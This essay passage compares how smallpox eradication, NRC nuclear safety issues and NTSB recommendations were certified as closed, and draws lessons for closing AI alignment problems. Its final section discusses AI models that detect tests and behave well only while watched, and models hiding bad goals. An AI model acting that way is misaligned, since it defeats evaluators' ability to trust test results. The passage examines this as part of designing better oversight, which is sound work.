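According to *Smallpox and its Eradication*, WHO's history of the campaign, certification allowed countries to abolish two "valuable but expensive" measures: routine vaccination and the requirement that travellers show vaccination certificates. But ending vaccination also meant that a returning virus would meet a less protected population. In terms of the earlier rule for closing a problem, the closure itself raised L, the loss if the hazard came back, so p had to be very small.

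The commission was certifying the end of natural smallpox transmission, not the absence of the virus from laboratories. The two-year count therefore did not restart in 1978, when two people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox, apparently after the virus escaped from a university laboratory, and one of them died. The commission also recommended that WHO keep a reserve of vaccine and continue to investigate suspected cases.

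An earlier, less successful register shows why that follow-up matters. *Certification*, a chapter of the same history, describes a register of countries in the Americas that had eliminated *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever and dengue. A country joined once a final survey found none. Even if the survey was accurate, mosquitoes could return from neighbouring countries, and over the following decades they recolonised most of the region.

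### Nuclear power: one issue closed twice

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a list of generic safety issues, possible safety problems that affect more than one nuclear plant. Anyone can propose one. Under the current procedure, staff first check whether the proposal is well defined, significant and not already covered by another programme. They then assess the risk and, if the risk justifies action, pass the issue to the office that can change the rules or require plants to respond.

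For many years, the staff also ranked issues as high, medium, low or "drop", partly by comparing the radiation exposure that a fix would prevent with its cost. They estimated the benefit roughly as follows:

benefit = N · T · ΔF · R

Here N is the number of reactors affected, T is their average remaining life in years, ΔF is the reduction in each reactor's yearly chance of an accident, and R is the total radiation dose to the public from such an accident, measured in person-rem (the sum of the doses to everyone exposed). Suppose a fix would lower the yearly chance by one in a million at each of 100 reactors with 20 years left, and an accident would cause a dose of one million person-rem. The fix would prevent an expected 2,000 person-rem. At the $1,000 per person-rem that the NRC then used, it would be worth up to about $2 million.

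This puts the comparison between p · L and c into practice, but the NRC's experience shows that much can depend on a number that turns out to be wrong.

After a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, pumps draw the spilled water from the bottom of the building and send it back to cool the core. The escaping steam and water can tear insulation off nearby pipes, and the debris can clog the screens in front of the pumps. The NRC listed this problem in 1979 as issue A-43. In 1985 it closed the issue with better guidance for future designs. It did not require changes at existing plants, because its analysis did not find that the safety benefit justified the cost.

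In July 1992, a safety valve opened at the Barsebäck nuclear plant in Sweden. The steam jet stripped insulation from pipes, and the debris clogged some of the emergency cooling strainers much faster than engineers had expected. Barsebäck was a boiling-water reactor, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first dealt with plants of that type. In 1996, it opened a new issue, GSI-191, for pressurised-water reactors.

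In 2004 the NRC asked the operators of these plants to evaluate their screens and finish any necessary changes by the end of 2007. Operators installed much larger strainers. Later tests showed that chemical reactions in the water could produce material that worsened clogging, and researchers also had to consider fine debris that passed through the strainers and reached the core. The NRC closed GSI-191 in July 2019, after concluding that the remaining risk from debris in the core was low. Some plants still had to complete their responses to the 2004 request.

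The second closure took 23 years and rested on tests of the actual hazard, while the first had relied much more on predictions about how debris would behave. The NRC opened a new entry with a new number rather than formally reversing its 1985 decision, so someone who looked only at A-43 would still find a resolved issue. A list of alignment problems would need to link an old closure to any later entry about the same hazard, especially since researchers often rename problems.

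### Transport: closed does not mean fixed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to make them. It tracks each recommendation and, when it closes one, labels it with the reason.

| NTSB label | Meaning | Nearest fate of an alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the Board recommended | Solved, if the action worked |
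| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the aim in another way | Solved, if the action worked |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not do enough, and the Board sees no use in pressing further | Still open |
| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the Board that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary | Dissolved |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation | Obsolete |
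| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation replaces it | Split or reworded |

The most useful label for a list of alignment problems may be "Unacceptable Action", which lets the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) end fruitless correspondence about a recommendation without implying that the danger is gone. For example, after a 2004 helicopter crash killed ten people, the NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require terrain warning systems on larger passenger helicopters. The FAA eventually required them only on air ambulances, and the NTSB closed the recommendation with that label.

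In January 2020, a helicopter without such a system crashed into a hillside near Calabasas, California, killing nine people. Investigators doubted that a warning would have saved them, because the pilot had become disoriented in cloud. The crash doesn't prove that the FAA was wrong. But the label had kept the disagreement on record, so anyone investigating could see that the entry had closed without the recommended change.

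Even "Acceptable Action" means only that the recipient did enough to satisfy the recommendation. The Board assigns the label without waiting to see whether accidents stop. An AI developer that added a monitor after an evaluator recommended one could earn the same label the day it switched the monitor on, before anyone knew how many failures it would catch.

### How the procedures compare

| | Who decides | Main evidence | Minimum wait | Partial closure | Reopening |
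|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay prizes | The institute, advised by experts | A published proof that mathematicians accept | Two years after publication | No | Refusals only, after two more years |
| Smallpox | WHO, advised by independent commissions | An active search that finds no cases | Two years after the last case | Yes, by country or region | Investigation of any suspected case |
| NRC issues | The regulator | Risk estimates, tests and new requirements | None | Yes, by reactor type | Usually a new issue |
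| NTSB recommendations | The Board | The recipient's account of what it has done | None | Yes, by recipient | Usually a new recommendation |

Clay and the smallpox commissions, the two bodies with a fixed wait, both set it at two years but for different purposes. Clay's wait gives mathematicians time to find a mistake already in a published result, while the smallpox commissions allowed time for any hidden chain of infection to surface. An alignment problem could need either kind of wait, but leaving a result in print for two years would do little to expose a rare failure in a deployed model.

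These procedures also leave the decision to close a problem to someone other than whoever solved it. Alpöge did not certify his own proof, and governments did not certify themselves free of smallpox. By contrast, AI companies still write most of the assessments of their own models, and outside reviewers such as METR often have to rely on the company's account.

### Where the comparison with alignment fails

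Smallpox teams could announce their visits, show people pictures of the disease and advertise a reward for reporting cases without changing how the virus behaved. People might hide a case, so the commissions that certified eradication chose where to inspect. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Letting inspectors choose the test at short notice would stop a company from preparing for it, but would not stop the model from detecting it. Inspectors would also need records of ordinary use, or some way to check whether detecting the test had changed the result.

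The smallpox virus also changed so little during the campaign that the search methods kept working. A case in 1979 would have looked much like a case in 1967, so searchers could carry their experience from one country to the next. Nobody has similar grounds to assume that a more capable model would hide a bad goal the same way as its predecessor.

Reactors change slowly as well. Many of the plants that were running when the NRC opened GSI-191 in 1996 were still running when it closed the issue in 2019, so the answer was still useful after 23 years. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that September. If researchers began a two-year wait with Opus 4.6, their record would probably cover a model that few people still used by the end.

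For AI, it would be better to measure the waiting period in models than in years. A team could require a failure to stay below an agreed rate in, say, three successive models, with fresh tests for each. That could take less than a year at the present pace, and it would test whether the fix survives the move to a new model, the kind of change most likely to undo it. But results from the third model would be little evidence of how a fourth would behave if it were much better at recognising tests. With smallpox, the absence of cases meant much the same late in the waiting period as it did at the start.
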